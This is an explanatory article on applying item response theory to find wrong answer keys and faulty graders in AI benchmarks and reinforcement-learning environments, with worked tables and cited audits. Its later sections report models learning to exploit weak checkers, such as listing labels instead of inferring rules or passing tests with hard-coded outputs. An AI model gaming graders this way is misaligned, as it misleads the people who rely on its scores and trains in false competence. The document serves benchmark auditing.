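# Using item response theory to find defective grading in AI benchmarks and training environments

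## Items, graders and the table of results

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that relate a test taker's chance of answering a question correctly to the test taker's ability and the properties of the question. Psychometricians developed it for examinations, and standardized tests such as the Graduate Record Examination and the SAT rely on it. Over the past decade, researchers have applied it to AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which they compare AI models, partly to find faulty questions. When strong models keep failing a question that weak models pass, the answer key or the grading program may be wrong. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning environments, where a model practises tasks and learns from the scores a grading program gives it.

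An item is one question or task together with the key or program that grades it, so a sound question with a broken grader counts as a bad item. The grader is whatever decides pass or fail: an answer key, a script that compares the model's answer with the key, a set of unit tests (short programs that check whether code does what it should), or a second model acting as judge. Let a panel of models attempt every item, write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the result is a response matrix, with one row per model and one column per item. An invented example with five models and five items looks like this:

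| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Items 1 to 4 show the pattern expected of good exam questions. Only the weakest model fails item 1, only the strongest passes item 4, and no model passes a harder item after failing an easier one. Item 5 reverses this pattern, because models D and E, which do worst on the other items, pass it while A, B and C fail. The table doesn't show why, but someone with time to check only one grader should check item 5's.

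The method needs only the matrix of results, which Land and Bikel call a modest requirement in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026). In practice, the matrix can be hard to get. Leaderboards tend to publish averages, and often only the organizers have the item-by-item results, as Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues pointed out in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021).

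### The two-parameter model

IRT treats a model's ability, written θ, as a hidden quantity and infers it from the pattern of passes and fails. *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (Baker, 2001) describes the usual scale, which is centred on zero and in practice runs from about −3 to +3. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) explains that an ability of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the population whose answers were used to estimate the item parameters. For an AI benchmark that population is the panel of models, so a model's θ falls if stronger models join the panel and the analyst reruns the fit.

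Each item has two numbers of its own. Difficulty, b, is a point on the ability scale: the ability at which a test taker has an even chance of passing. Discrimination, a, is the steepness with which the chance of passing rises around that point. Rodriguez and colleagues explain the pair with two quiz players, Ken, who is good at trivia, and Burt, who is not. The further a player's ability exceeds a question's difficulty, the likelier a right answer, and discrimination multiplies that gap. In symbols,

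P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when its input is zero, which happens when ability equals difficulty. Land and Bikel credit this two-parameter form to the statistician Allan Birnbaum's 1968 work.

For an item with b = 0.5 and a = 1.5, a weak model with θ = −1 has a(θ − b) = 1.5 × (−1.5) = −2.25, so its chance of passing is σ(−2.25), or about 0.10. A model with θ = 0.5 matches the item's difficulty and passes half the time. A strong model with θ = 2 has a(θ − b) = +2.25 and passes with probability of about 0.90. If a were only 0.2, the three probabilities would be 0.43, 0.50 and 0.57, and an evaluator would learn almost nothing from the item about which models are strong. If a were −1.5, they would be 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10, and a weak model like Burt would consistently beat a strong one like Ken, as on item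 5 in the table. Fuller versions of the model add a floor for lucky guesses and a ceiling for items that even the strongest models miss.

The item response model rests on three assumptions. The first is that a single number represents everything the test measures about a language model. The second is that, once that number is fixed, passing one item gives no further information about passing another. The third is that test takers answer independently of one another, which is doubtful for language models that share training data and designs. Baker notes that a and b describe only the shape of an item's curve, and that whether the item measures some part of the ability in question is a separate matter. A negative estimate of a is therefore only a statistical reason to have somebody inspect the item.

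### How grading goes wrong

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) sorts the defects in nine benchmarks into wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and grading issues, where the last category mostly covers graders that reject right answers. Graders that accept wrong answers should have their own category, especially when the grader is a program or a judging model.

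Some wrong keys are factual errors. In MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam of some 14,000 questions, the answer marked correct for one question is that blood lactate falls during high-intensity exercise. Others have mechanical causes. In a set of Thai school exams, text-recognition software misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking numeral for three, which removed the right answer from the list of options. Such errors also spread, because developers often build new benchmarks from old ones. Land and Bikel found reasoning errors from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems, in later benchmarks whose developers had assumed the labels were correct.

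An ambiguous question has more than one defensible answer, but its key allows only one. Some medical questions in MMLU depend on what is "second most common", which varies by country and year. Correcting the key cannot fix such a question.

A grader can mark a correct answer wrong even when the question and the key are both fine. One GSM8K problem asks how many dollars Peter pays for 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The answer is 7. Truong and colleagues found that the grader behind the results they analyzed marked "$7" right and "$7.00" wrong, so a model that used the question's own price format failed despite doing the sum correctly. The same grader took the last number in a response as the answer, did not match "15.0" with "15", and treated "3 PM" and "15:00" as different times.

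Reviewers who read only the question and the key will miss faults of this kind. To find them, they have to compare the models' responses with the grader's verdicts. These faults can also account for most of a benchmark's invalid questions. When Truong and colleagues had people inspect the first 100 GSM8K questions with those verdicts, about 30 proved invalid, 93% of them because of the grader. Ambiguity and wrong keys accounted for about one question each. These proportions come from one benchmark graded by one overly strict script, and would be quite different for a multiple-choice exam, where the grader only compares letters.

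Other graders accept wrong answers. A set of unit tests that tries only three inputs will pass a program that has the three expected outputs written in by hand. Judging models and rubrics can make the same mistake, and an item can then fit more than one category. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, tests whether models will reproduce a stereotype. It asks, in mock-Australian slang, for a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur" for a graphic novel. Truong and colleagues classify it as an ambiguous question, but it also led to wrong grades, because models that missed the slang and wrote a story about birds scored better than models that understood it.

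### Rankings and rewards

A defect in a benchmark denies credit to models that deserve it or gives credit to models that do not. Suppose item 5 in the table is a yes-or-no question with its key reversed. C and D are now tied at two points each, but with the correct key, C would have three and D would have one.

Even a much smaller share of bad items than one in five can distort the scores of strong models. Imagine 1,000 items, of which 50 have broken graders that mark every model wrong. A model that solves 80% of the sound items fails 240 in all, and broken graders cause about a fifth of those failures. A model that solves 99% of the sound items fails about 60, and broken graders cause five-sixths of them. Near the top of the table, scores then reflect luck with the defects more than skill. Something similar happened with GSM8K. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found about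 5% of its questions invalid; the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the revision and second from the top afterwards. Image recognition has the same problem. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit with 103 vision models, found that between 42% and 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate models on one benchmark were on images the auditors had flagged as mislabeled.

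In reinforcement learning, grading errors can damage the model itself. The model attempts a task many times, the grader's score for each attempt serves as the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A grader that rejects "$7.00" trains the model to leave off the zeros, which does little harm. A grader that fails most correct solutions to a programming task trains the model to produce whatever odd solutions pass, and one that passes programs with hard-coded outputs trains it to write them.

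There is less direct evidence about training than about rankings. Land and Bikel warn that mislabeled items also reach the training data of reward models, which learn from labeled comparisons to score other models' responses. Among the six reward models in their panel, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key on 78% of the preference items that Land and Bikel had detected as mislabeled, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it towards the benchmarks, and the response matrix cannot show which. Land and Bikel also allow that pairs of responses with no clear winner may be usable in training, where noise averages out over many examples. Errors from a faulty grading script do not average out in this way, because the script returns the same wrong verdict every time a model gives the same right answer.

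### From exams to language models

Baker dates IRT as a theory of measurement to a 1943 paper by D. N. Lawley. Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service then did much of the work of developing it, and the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch contributed a simpler model in which all items discriminate equally. Exam offices have long found wrong keys without IRT, by using a correlation. The University of Washington's guide for instructors, *Understanding Item Analyses*, defines a question's discrimination as the correlation between students' results on it and their total scores on all the other questions. This item-rest correlation is 0.65 for item 3 and −0.87 for item 5 in the table above. According to the guide, a negative value can indicate a wrong key, because the better-prepared students chose a correct option and the key gave them no credit.

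*Basic Item Analysis for Multiple-Choice Tests* (Kehoe, 1995) gives teachers the more specific advice to suspect the key when students choose one supposedly wrong option more often than any other, especially if those students tend to have high total scores. The University of Washington guide, citing a 1973 textbook, cautions that the total score comes from the test itself, so these statistics show whether an item is consistent with the rest of the test, but judging its validity takes some outside evidence. The same caution applies to AI benchmarks.

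Two groups applied IRT to machine learning in 2016. In *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues fitted it to the results of 128 classifiers, programs that sort data points into categories. Lalor and colleagues introduced it to natural language processing, with people as the test takers. They gave each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs to about 1,000 online workers, who judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. They wanted a well-calibrated test, and they discarded items that fitted the model badly or discriminated poorly, without checking in each case whether the label was wrong.

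Rodriguez and colleagues made that question explicit in 2021. They replaced the human respondents with 161 systems from the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 11,873 questions in its development set, and allowed discrimination to be negative so that they could identify bad items. The item with the most negative discrimination is "Why did demand for rentals decrease?", and its keyed answer is that demand for higher-quality housing increased. *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a 2024 tutorial by Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, included a session on finding annotation errors.

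Audits of benchmarks for large language models came next. Truong and colleagues used responses from 40 to 91 models per benchmark. They ranked items by the correlations between them rather than by a fitted discrimination, although they derived the expected sign of those correlations from Rasch's model. Reviewers, including two licensed medical professionals and a native speaker of Thai, checked 50 flagged items on each of nine benchmarks and found up to 84% defective on a single benchmark. In May 2026, Land and Bikel applied an item response model with a floor and a ceiling to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. A judging model confirmed 95% of their 200 top-ranked items as mislabeled.

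## What theory predicts when a grader is wrong

A broken grader can invert an item's curve, so that stronger models pass less often, or it can leave the curve looking normal or even better than it should. The result depends on how often the grader fails correct answers and passes wrong ones, and on whether those errors become more common as models get stronger.

### Errors at a constant rate

Let P be the chance that a model's answer to an item is really right, so that P rises with ability. Suppose the grader rejects right answers at rate r and accepts wrong ones at rate f. A model can then pass in two ways. It can answer correctly and have the grader agree, which has probability P(1 − r), or it can answer wrongly and have the grader miss the mistake, which has probability (1 − P)f. The pass rate in the response matrix, Q, is the sum of the two:

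Q = f + (1 − r − f)P.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning, gives the same formula for a model's expected reward.

If r and f are the same for every model, the grader multiplies the curve by 1 − r − f and then adds f. With r = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.6. On the previous section's item with b = 0.5 and a = 1.5, weak, middling and strong models had chances of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 of answering correctly. With this grader, their chances of being marked correct are 0.16, 0.40 and 0.64, so the strong models lose the most but stay well ahead of the others.

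The item's covariance with the score on the other items also shrinks to 60% of its original value. If half the panel can solve the item, an item-rest correlation of 0.50 drops to about 0.31, which is common among sound items. A grader can therefore reject three in ten right answers without attracting scrutiny.

For the curve to fall, r + f must exceed 1, meaning that the grader accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Few graders are that bad on average. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of right answers to MATH-500 mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones. A judging model on the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, and even these rates add up to only about 0.5. But they are averages over many problems, and a single item can be far worse. For the popsicle problem, whose script checks for "$7", r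 is the share of right answers that models write in a form the script does not recognize, such as "$7.00".

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived that the sign of Youden's index, 1 − r − f, also decides whether reinforcement learning with a noisy grader improves a model or makes it worse. They then trained a small model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors. As predicted, its accuracy rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative.

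### Errors that grow with ability

Constant error rates are a convenience, and real graders need not have them. If r and f vary with ability, the slope of the observed curve is

Q′ = (1 − r − f)P′ − r′P + f′(1 − P),

where a prime marks the rate of change with ability. The term −r′P pulls the curve down whenever the grader rejects more right answers from stronger models. It does most damage where P is high, because models that rarely solve an item have few right answers to lose.

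This makes a reversal much easier to get. Suppose the grader never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0). Weak models solve an item 50% of the time, and the grader rejects 10% of their right answers, so their pass rate is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Strong models solve it 95% of the time, but the grader rejects 60% of their right answers, so their pass rate is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. The item has a negative slope even though r + f is below 1 for both groups, which means the grader is better than chance for each. With the weak models at 0.45, the slope is negative whenever the grader rejects more than about 53% of the strong models' right answers.

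Whether rejection grows with ability depends on how the models write their responses. Truong and colleagues found that the last number in a response, which the popsicle script took as the answer, sometimes only restated a condition from the question. If stronger models more often end by checking their work, the script penalizes them for it. But stronger models are also better at following instructions about answer format, so where the prompt gives such instructions, a strict script may reject mostly weak models' answers, making the slope steeper than the true one. We therefore can't tell from theory alone whether a strict grader will raise or lower the slope.

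The prediction is clearer for ambiguous questions, at least when one reading takes more care than the other or is more natural. In one GSM8K problem, James takes a four-hour carriage ride. One hour is free, the first paid hour costs $15 and "each hour after that is twice the cost". If the price doubles every hour, he pays 15 + 30 + 60 = $105. If every later hour costs twice as much as the first paid hour, he pays 15 + 30 + 30 = $75, which is the keyed answer. Land and Bikel consider the first reading more natural, and every frontier reasoning model in their data used it. For those models r is close to 1, although none of them made an arithmetic mistake.

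Ambiguity can also reverse only part of a curve. Suppose weak models pass an item 20% of the time and middling models 80%, while strong models notice a second defensible reading and split evenly between the two, so they pass about 50% of the time. The curve rises and then falls. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, list this shape as one sign of a bad item, along with full inversion and a weak association with the rest of the test. They point out that an item may behave normally for weak test takers and become noisy only for strong ones. A single slope estimate averages over the rise and the fall. In this example, it would probably be positive for a panel that covers the whole range and negative for a panel of only middling and strong models.

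### Wrong keys

When the answer key is wrong, r is 1 because a right answer never passes. The prediction then depends on f, the chance that a wrong answer matches the key, which varies greatly between answer formats.

With two options, any model that misses the right answer picks the keyed one, so f is also 1 and Q = 1 − P, the mirror image of the original curve. Since 1 − σ(x) = σ(−x), an item that follows the two-parameter model keeps its difficulty, but its discrimination changes sign.

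A four-option item has three wrong answers. If models' wrong answers spread evenly across them, f is one third, and a model that guesses passes a quarter of the time, as it would with a correct key. The wrong key changes results only for models that can solve the item, and their pass rate falls to zero. The table gives the figures for other formats.

| Answer format | f | r + f | Pass rate of a guessing model | Pass rate of a model that solves the item |
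|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Four options | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ten options | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Free answer | near 0 | barely above 1 | near 0 | 0 |

The reversal is always present, but it shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. With ten options, the pass rate falls only from one in ten to zero as ability rises.

Wrong answers rarely spread evenly. If the key contains a tempting mistake that attracts 60% of the wrong answers, a model that has a 25% chance of being right passes 45% of the time, and the fall to zero as ability rises is easy to see. If the key marks an absurd option because of a typing error, hardly any model chooses it at any level of ability. Errors in the key that come from bad reasoning are therefore easier to detect with these statistics than typing errors.

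Free answers are the extreme case, because thousands of wrong numbers are possible and few models will produce the particular one in the key. Gupta and Joshi report an example from a training method that uses a model's own most common answer as the key. At the start of training, only 37% of these keys were correct, but 92% of the resulting grades were, because wrong answers seldom matched a wrong key. In a fixed benchmark, a wrong key therefore produces a column of zeros, which has no slope and no defined correlation with anything else. An unsolved research problem would produce the same column.

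There is an exception when models make the same mistake as the key. In another GSM8K problem, Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the key has 150, which, as Land and Bikel note, amounts to giving Nancy one apple a day. A weak model that misreads the problem in the same way will pass, and the item then has a slight negative slope. Land and Bikel used a multiple-choice version that does not include 240 as an option. A model that works out the correct answer still has to choose a wrong one, and the algebra does not predict which.

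An easy item with a reversed key can also produce nothing but zeros. If even the weakest model in the panel would get the item right, the mirrored curve is near zero across the whole panel. Land and Bikel found 27 items on which every model except the reward models disagreed with the key. They had to leave these items out of the fit because the scores didn't vary. After reading them, they judged 22 to be mislabeled and the other five to be matters of taste. The items were mostly choices between two responses, where difficulty is an unlikely explanation for unanimous failure. It makes sense to send such items to reviewers by a separate rule.

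A grader can have the same effect as a wrong key even when the keyed answer is correct. In one multiple-choice mathematics item, options A and C are the same point in polar coordinates and differ only by a space in the source code, but the key accepts only C. If strong models pick the first correct option, nearly all of them choose A and are marked wrong.

Judging models can do something similar when they have no reference answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Variation in Verification* that such judges tend to solve the problem themselves and then compare answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of their wrongful rejections contained an error in the judge's own solution, so the judge's wrong answer served as the answer key.

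### Floors and ceilings

A two-parameter curve always covers the full range between 0 and 1. The mirrored curve of a two-option item with a wrong key still does, but most of the damaged curves above do not. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, originally to allow for lucky guesses on multiple-choice exams:

P(pass) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

The four-parameter model, which M. A. Barton and Frederic Lord examined in 1981, also adds a ceiling, d. Its original purpose was to allow for careless slips by able people:

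P(pass) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

At θ = b, σ equals one half, so the difficulty b is now the ability at which the pass rate is midway between the floor c and the ceiling d. A sound four-option item would have c near 0.25 and d near 1.

If a grader has constant error rates, substituting σ(a(θ − b)) for P makes Q a four-parameter curve with c = f and d = 1 − r. In the worked example, the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.7, while a and b are still 1.5 and 0.5. A two-parameter fit makes this item look weakly discriminating, but a four-parameter fit shows that it discriminates well and that something stops strong models from passing more than 70% of the time. On a free-answer item, where lucky guesses should be rare, a floor well above zero suggests that the grader accepts wrong answers.

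In the four-parameter model, an item with a wrong key has a ceiling d below its floor c. For four options, c = 0.25 and d = 0, so the curve is 0.25 − 0.25σ(a(θ − b)). This equals 0.25σ(−a(θ − b)), which has a floor of 0, a ceiling of 0.25 and a negative discrimination, so an analyst has to choose between the two descriptions. Land and Bikel keep a > 0 for every item, so wrong keys show up in the ceiling.

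The two-parameter model can only approximate such an item. Matching a pass rate of 0.25 at θ = −1 and 0.01 at θ = 2 requires a ≈ −1.2 and b ≈ −1.9, which puts the panel on the lower tail of a falling curve. The sign of a is right, but the curve also implies that a model at θ = −3 would pass 77% of the time, when it would really be guessing and pass 25%.

An item can also appear to have a low ceiling when its grading is sound. Land and Bikel name three possible causes: a wrong key, a question with no single best answer, and an item that is too hard for the best models in the panel. A sound free-answer item with b = 4 and a = 1.5 has a pass rate of 0.05 at θ = 2. If no model in the panel has a higher θ, the results look much like those of an item with a ceiling close to zero. Checking whether weaker models do better can help, because they should not do better on a sound item that is merely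 hard. The extra parameters are also harder to estimate, which matters when choosing a fitting procedure.

### Why sound items should agree with one another

So far we have assumed that a sound item's curve rises. Truong and colleagues derive this from the assumption, which most people who publish benchmark results already accept, that a model's average score is a fair summary of how good it is.

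They turn this into the assumption that the total score is a sufficient statistic for ability, which means that once the total is known, knowing which items a model passed adds no information about its ability. They also keep IRT's usual assumption of independence between items.

Two sets of results can have the same total and differ only on items j and k. In the first set, the model passed j and failed k, and in the second, it failed j and passed k. If the total is sufficient, neither set is evidence of higher ability than the other, so the ratio of the first set's probability to the second's must be the same at every ability θ. Because the items are independent at a given ability, this ratio equals the odds of passing j divided by the odds of passing k, where the odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing.

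A constant ratio is a severe restriction. Suppose two items both have b = 0, but one has a = 2 and the other a = 1. The ratio of their odds is e^(2θ)/e^θ = e^θ, which is about 7.4 for a model with θ = 2 and 0.14 for one with θ = −2. A model that passes only the sharper item is therefore probably stronger than one that passes only the other, and the total misses this. For the total to lose nothing, the logarithm of the odds must rise with ability in the same way for every item, and items can differ only by a constant. On a suitable ability scale this gives

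P(pass) = σ(θ − b),

which is the Rasch model.

The claim about correlations follows from all these curves rising. If we draw two models at random from the panel, the more able one has a better chance of passing each item. The product of its advantages on items j and k is therefore never negative, and the average of this product over all pairs of models is twice the covariance between the two items. So, apart from sampling noise, sound items cannot have a negative covariance, and each must correlate positively with the total. If an item's results contradict this, at least one of the assumptions is false.

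Hardly any benchmark satisfies the Rasch model, since real items differ in how sharply they discriminate. The last step does not need that model. It assumes only a single ability, responses that are independent given that ability, and curves that never fall but can otherwise have any shape. *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (2013) recalls a 1986 warning from Paul Holland and Paul Rosenbaum that independence given a hidden quantity puts no constraint on the data if that quantity can take enough values. Some version of the model would then fit any response matrix. Holland and Rosenbaum suggested also requiring that the curves never fall, which makes the model testable.

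A negative correlation is therefore evidence against the assumptions taken together. Concluding that a particular item's grader is wrong requires a further inference, which can go wrong in several ways.

### Several abilities

Truong and colleagues themselves work out what happens when a benchmark measures more than one ability. Each item then has a list of weights, or loadings, λ, which describe how much each ability helps with it. To a first approximation, the covariance between items j and k has the same sign as

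λⱼᵀ Σ λₖ,

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the abilities across the panel. Geometrically, the sign is negative when the two lists of loadings, after rescaling by Σ, point more than 90 degrees apart.

Suppose a benchmark has mathematics items and Thai-language items, and each kind depends only on its own ability. The formula then reduces to the covariance between the two abilities. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at Thai, the covariance is positive and causes no problem. But if the panel includes many small models trained heavily on mathematics and less on other languages, the covariance may be negative. In that case, if nine in ten items are mathematics, the Thai items will correlate negatively with the rest of the test, and the method will flag them even though nothing is wrong with them.

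Sound items can correlate negatively only if some abilities are negatively related in the panel or some ability lowers the chance of passing an item, however many abilities the test measures. Hardy and colleagues hypothesize that one general ability may dominate language models' results because the models all learn by predicting internet text, which would make such negative correlations less likely. They also warn that their method, which relies on the same expectation that items agree, may flag too many items on a strongly multidimensional test, and they suggest analyzing each topic separately in that case.

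Land and Bikel's results give some support to both sides. Their single ability scale predicted held-out responses well. But the six reward models performed above their overall level on benchmarks of preferred responses and below it on factual multiple-choice questions, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 on the ability scale. That difference is modest, since the models' standard deviation on the scale is 1, but it would matter more in a panel with a larger share of reward models.

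Higher ability can also lower the chance of passing when the grader is correct. A question writer may include a wrong option that appeals only to models that know enough to find it plausible. Weak models guess and pass a quarter of the time, while stronger ones choose that option, so the curve drops from 0.25 towards zero, just as it does when the answer key is wrong. No statistic computed from the response matrix can distinguish the two cases. Land and Bikel suspect that a few questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, were flagged because they contain such an option.

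### The majority decides who is able

The formulas don't determine which end of the ability scale means high ability. An analyst can add a constant to every θ and every b without changing any prediction, as Land and Bikel note, and can also stretch the scale if the discriminations shrink to match. Reversing the scale doesn't change the predictions either, because a(θ − b) stays the same when every θ, b and a changes sign. Analysts therefore have to choose a direction, and in practice they call a model able if it passes most items.

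This method works as long as most items are sound. Suppose a share q of the items in a long benchmark have two options and a reversed key, and all items are equally sharp. Two sound items then have a positive correlation ρ, a sound and a reversed item have −ρ, and two reversed items have ρ because the same models fail both. A sound item's average correlation with the others is (1 − 2q)ρ, and a reversed item's is −(1 − 2q)ρ. With 10% of keys reversed, these averages are 0.8ρ and −0.8ρ, so the two groups are easy to separate. With 40% reversed, they are only 0.2ρ and −0.2ρ. If more than half are reversed, the signs swap and the method flags the sound items.

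No serious benchmark has most of its keys reversed. A faulty grading script shared by many items is a more realistic danger, and one such script caused nearly all the defects in the GSM8K questions that people inspected. The errors from a shared script are not random across items. A model that always writes prices with two decimals fails every price question that the "$7.00" script grades, and a model that writes whole dollars passes them. These items then correlate positively for a reason unrelated to arithmetic, and the total score partly measures the habit of dropping zeros. If the fault affects enough of the test, the items with the broken grader agree with the total, and an item with a more sensible grader looks like the outlier. Estimating ability from several benchmarks with different graders, as Land and Bikel did, should reduce this problem.

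### Graders that only strong models can fool

The remaining term in the slope formula, f′(1 − P), increases the curve's slope when the grader accepts wrong answers more often from strong models than from weak ones. There is direct evidence that judging models do this.

Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models solve problems from 12 benchmarks and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. For a fair comparison, they measured how often judges caught errors only on problems where every model had produced at least one wrong solution. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other visible slips, whereas strong models made a mistake early on and then reasoned consistently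 from it. The judges were also slightly better at recognizing right answers from strong models, so r did not grow with ability and could not offset the judges' lower detection of strong models' errors.

In this notation, f rises from 0.32 for the weak model to 0.83 for the strong one. Suppose r is zero and the weak model solves an item 20% of the time and the strong model 60%. The observed pass rates are then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.32 = 0.46 and 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.83 = 0.93. The gap between the models widens from 0.40 to 0.48, so the faulty grader makes the item look more discriminating than a perfect grader would. An item that neither model can solve would have pass rates of 0.32 and 0.83, and would look like a good question of moderate difficulty even though every pass was a grading error. These error rates are averages over many problems, and a judge with a reference answer would presumably make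 fewer such errors, but what matters for the test is the direction of the effect.

Grading programs can have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark in which models must infer a logical rule from examples. Its checker tests only whether the predicted labels are correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. They also report that these shortcuts become more common with more reasoning effort and longer training, and that a model too weak to find a loophole cannot use it. A test suite that checks only common cases probably favours capable models too, because their wrong programs usually handle those cases.

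A similar problem occurs in multiple-choice questions when the options give the answer away. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, reports that items with shortcuts or several writing flaws had higher discrimination than items without them. This may be because stronger models are better at spotting the clues. Either way, a steep positive slope doesn't prove that an item measures what its author intended.

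If every model can fool the grader, every model scores 1 on the item, so it looks like an easy question and has no negative slope to detect. This is a problem for screening training environments, because Gupta and Joshi conclude that wrongful acceptances do the most damage in reinforcement learning when a model can learn to trigger them. Random errors mostly slow learning, while these can make it stall or collapse.

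## How the parameters are fitted and items ranked for review

In an audit, the analyst cleans the response matrix, estimates each model's ability, and scores every item by how badly its results fit those abilities. Reviewers then inspect the worst-fitting items, most suspicious first. Their corrections change the matrix, so the analyst runs the calculation again.

### Cleaning the matrix

A corrupted row puts a model in the wrong place on the ability scale, so the rows need checking first. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) collected 168 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and compared the task-by-task results with the overall score wherever a run's description gave one. The file for a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6% listed all 500 tasks as failures, and the file for a Claude 3.7 Sonnet run with a reported score of 52.8% listed about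 90% of them as failures. Bulut dropped both runs. Keeping them would have made two capable models look weak, and the few tasks listed as solved in the second file would have looked slightly more like tasks that weak models pass.

The SWE-bench leaderboard counts a task that a run never attempted as a failure, which mixes crashes with wrong solutions. An audit of graders can instead leave the result blank, because the fitting programs can handle missing results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves to the results of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and removed every response for which the judge returned no valid score.

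The next step is to remove near-duplicate models. Item response models treat every row as an independent test taker, so ten fine-tuned copies of one weak model that all learned the same wrong answer would look like ten separate weak models beating the strong ones. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two rows of passes and fails had a correlation of 0.8 or more, and the closest remaining pair had 0.78. On a benchmark that models have nearly solved, such a cutoff may remove the models most useful for finding bad items. The strongest models there pass almost everything except the items with broken graders, so their rows look alike even if different companies trained them on different data. Before removing a model, it makes sense to check whether it shares a developer or a base model with the one it resembles.

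Near-duplicate items cause a similar problem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists paraphrases, duplicates and questions about the same passage as common violations of the assumption that responses to items are independent at a given ability. If a benchmark contains ten variants of a question with the same wrong key, the scores on each variant agree with the scores on the other nine.

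Finally, the analyst sets aside items that every model passes or every model fails, since they have no slope to estimate. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of their 20,986 items because every generative model gave the same answer, usually the right one. They removed another 137 on which the most common answer was invalid or tied. In Bulut's data, 27 of the 500 tasks had no successful run, which left 473 for the two-parameter fit. Items that all models fail still belong on a separate review list, for the reasons given in the previous section. Items that all models pass may have a grader that accepts anything, which the analyst can easily check by submitting a few deliberately wrong answers.

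### An example with six models

Suppose six models, numbered from weakest (M1) to strongest (M6), take a five-item test. The top five models pass item 1, the top four pass item 2, the top three pass item 3, and the top two pass item 4. Only the bottom three pass item 5.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total | Total without item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
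| M2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| M3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| M4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| M5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| M6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

(M5 and M6 have identical rows, so a real audit would keep only one of them. Both stay here to keep the arithmetic simple.)

The six models score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 on items 1 to 4, and only the three lowest scorers pass item 5. Item 5 has an item-rest correlation of −0.89, so it goes to the top of the review list.

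Bad items distort the scores that the analyst uses to find them. Item 3 is sound and separates the top half of the panel from the bottom half perfectly, but its item-rest correlation is only 0.45 because the rest score includes item 5, which gives a point to exactly the three models that fail item 3. Removing item 5 raises the correlation to 0.78 for item 3, from 0.46 to 0.61 for item 4, and from 0.69 to 0.75 for item 2, while item 1 hardly changes. Item 5 also makes M3 and M4 tie at three points each, although M4 is better.

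One bad item in a thousand would do very little damage, but several that fail in the same way can do a lot. For example, if the test contained a second copy of item 5, item 3's correlation would fall to −0.24, and item 3 would look defective even though it is sound.

### Fitting the curves

To fit the two-parameter curve P = σ(a(θ − b)), a program searches for the abilities θ, difficulties b and discriminations a that make the observed results most probable. The log-likelihood is the sum of ln P for every cell of the matrix where the model passed and ln(1 − P) for every cell where it failed. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a better fit.

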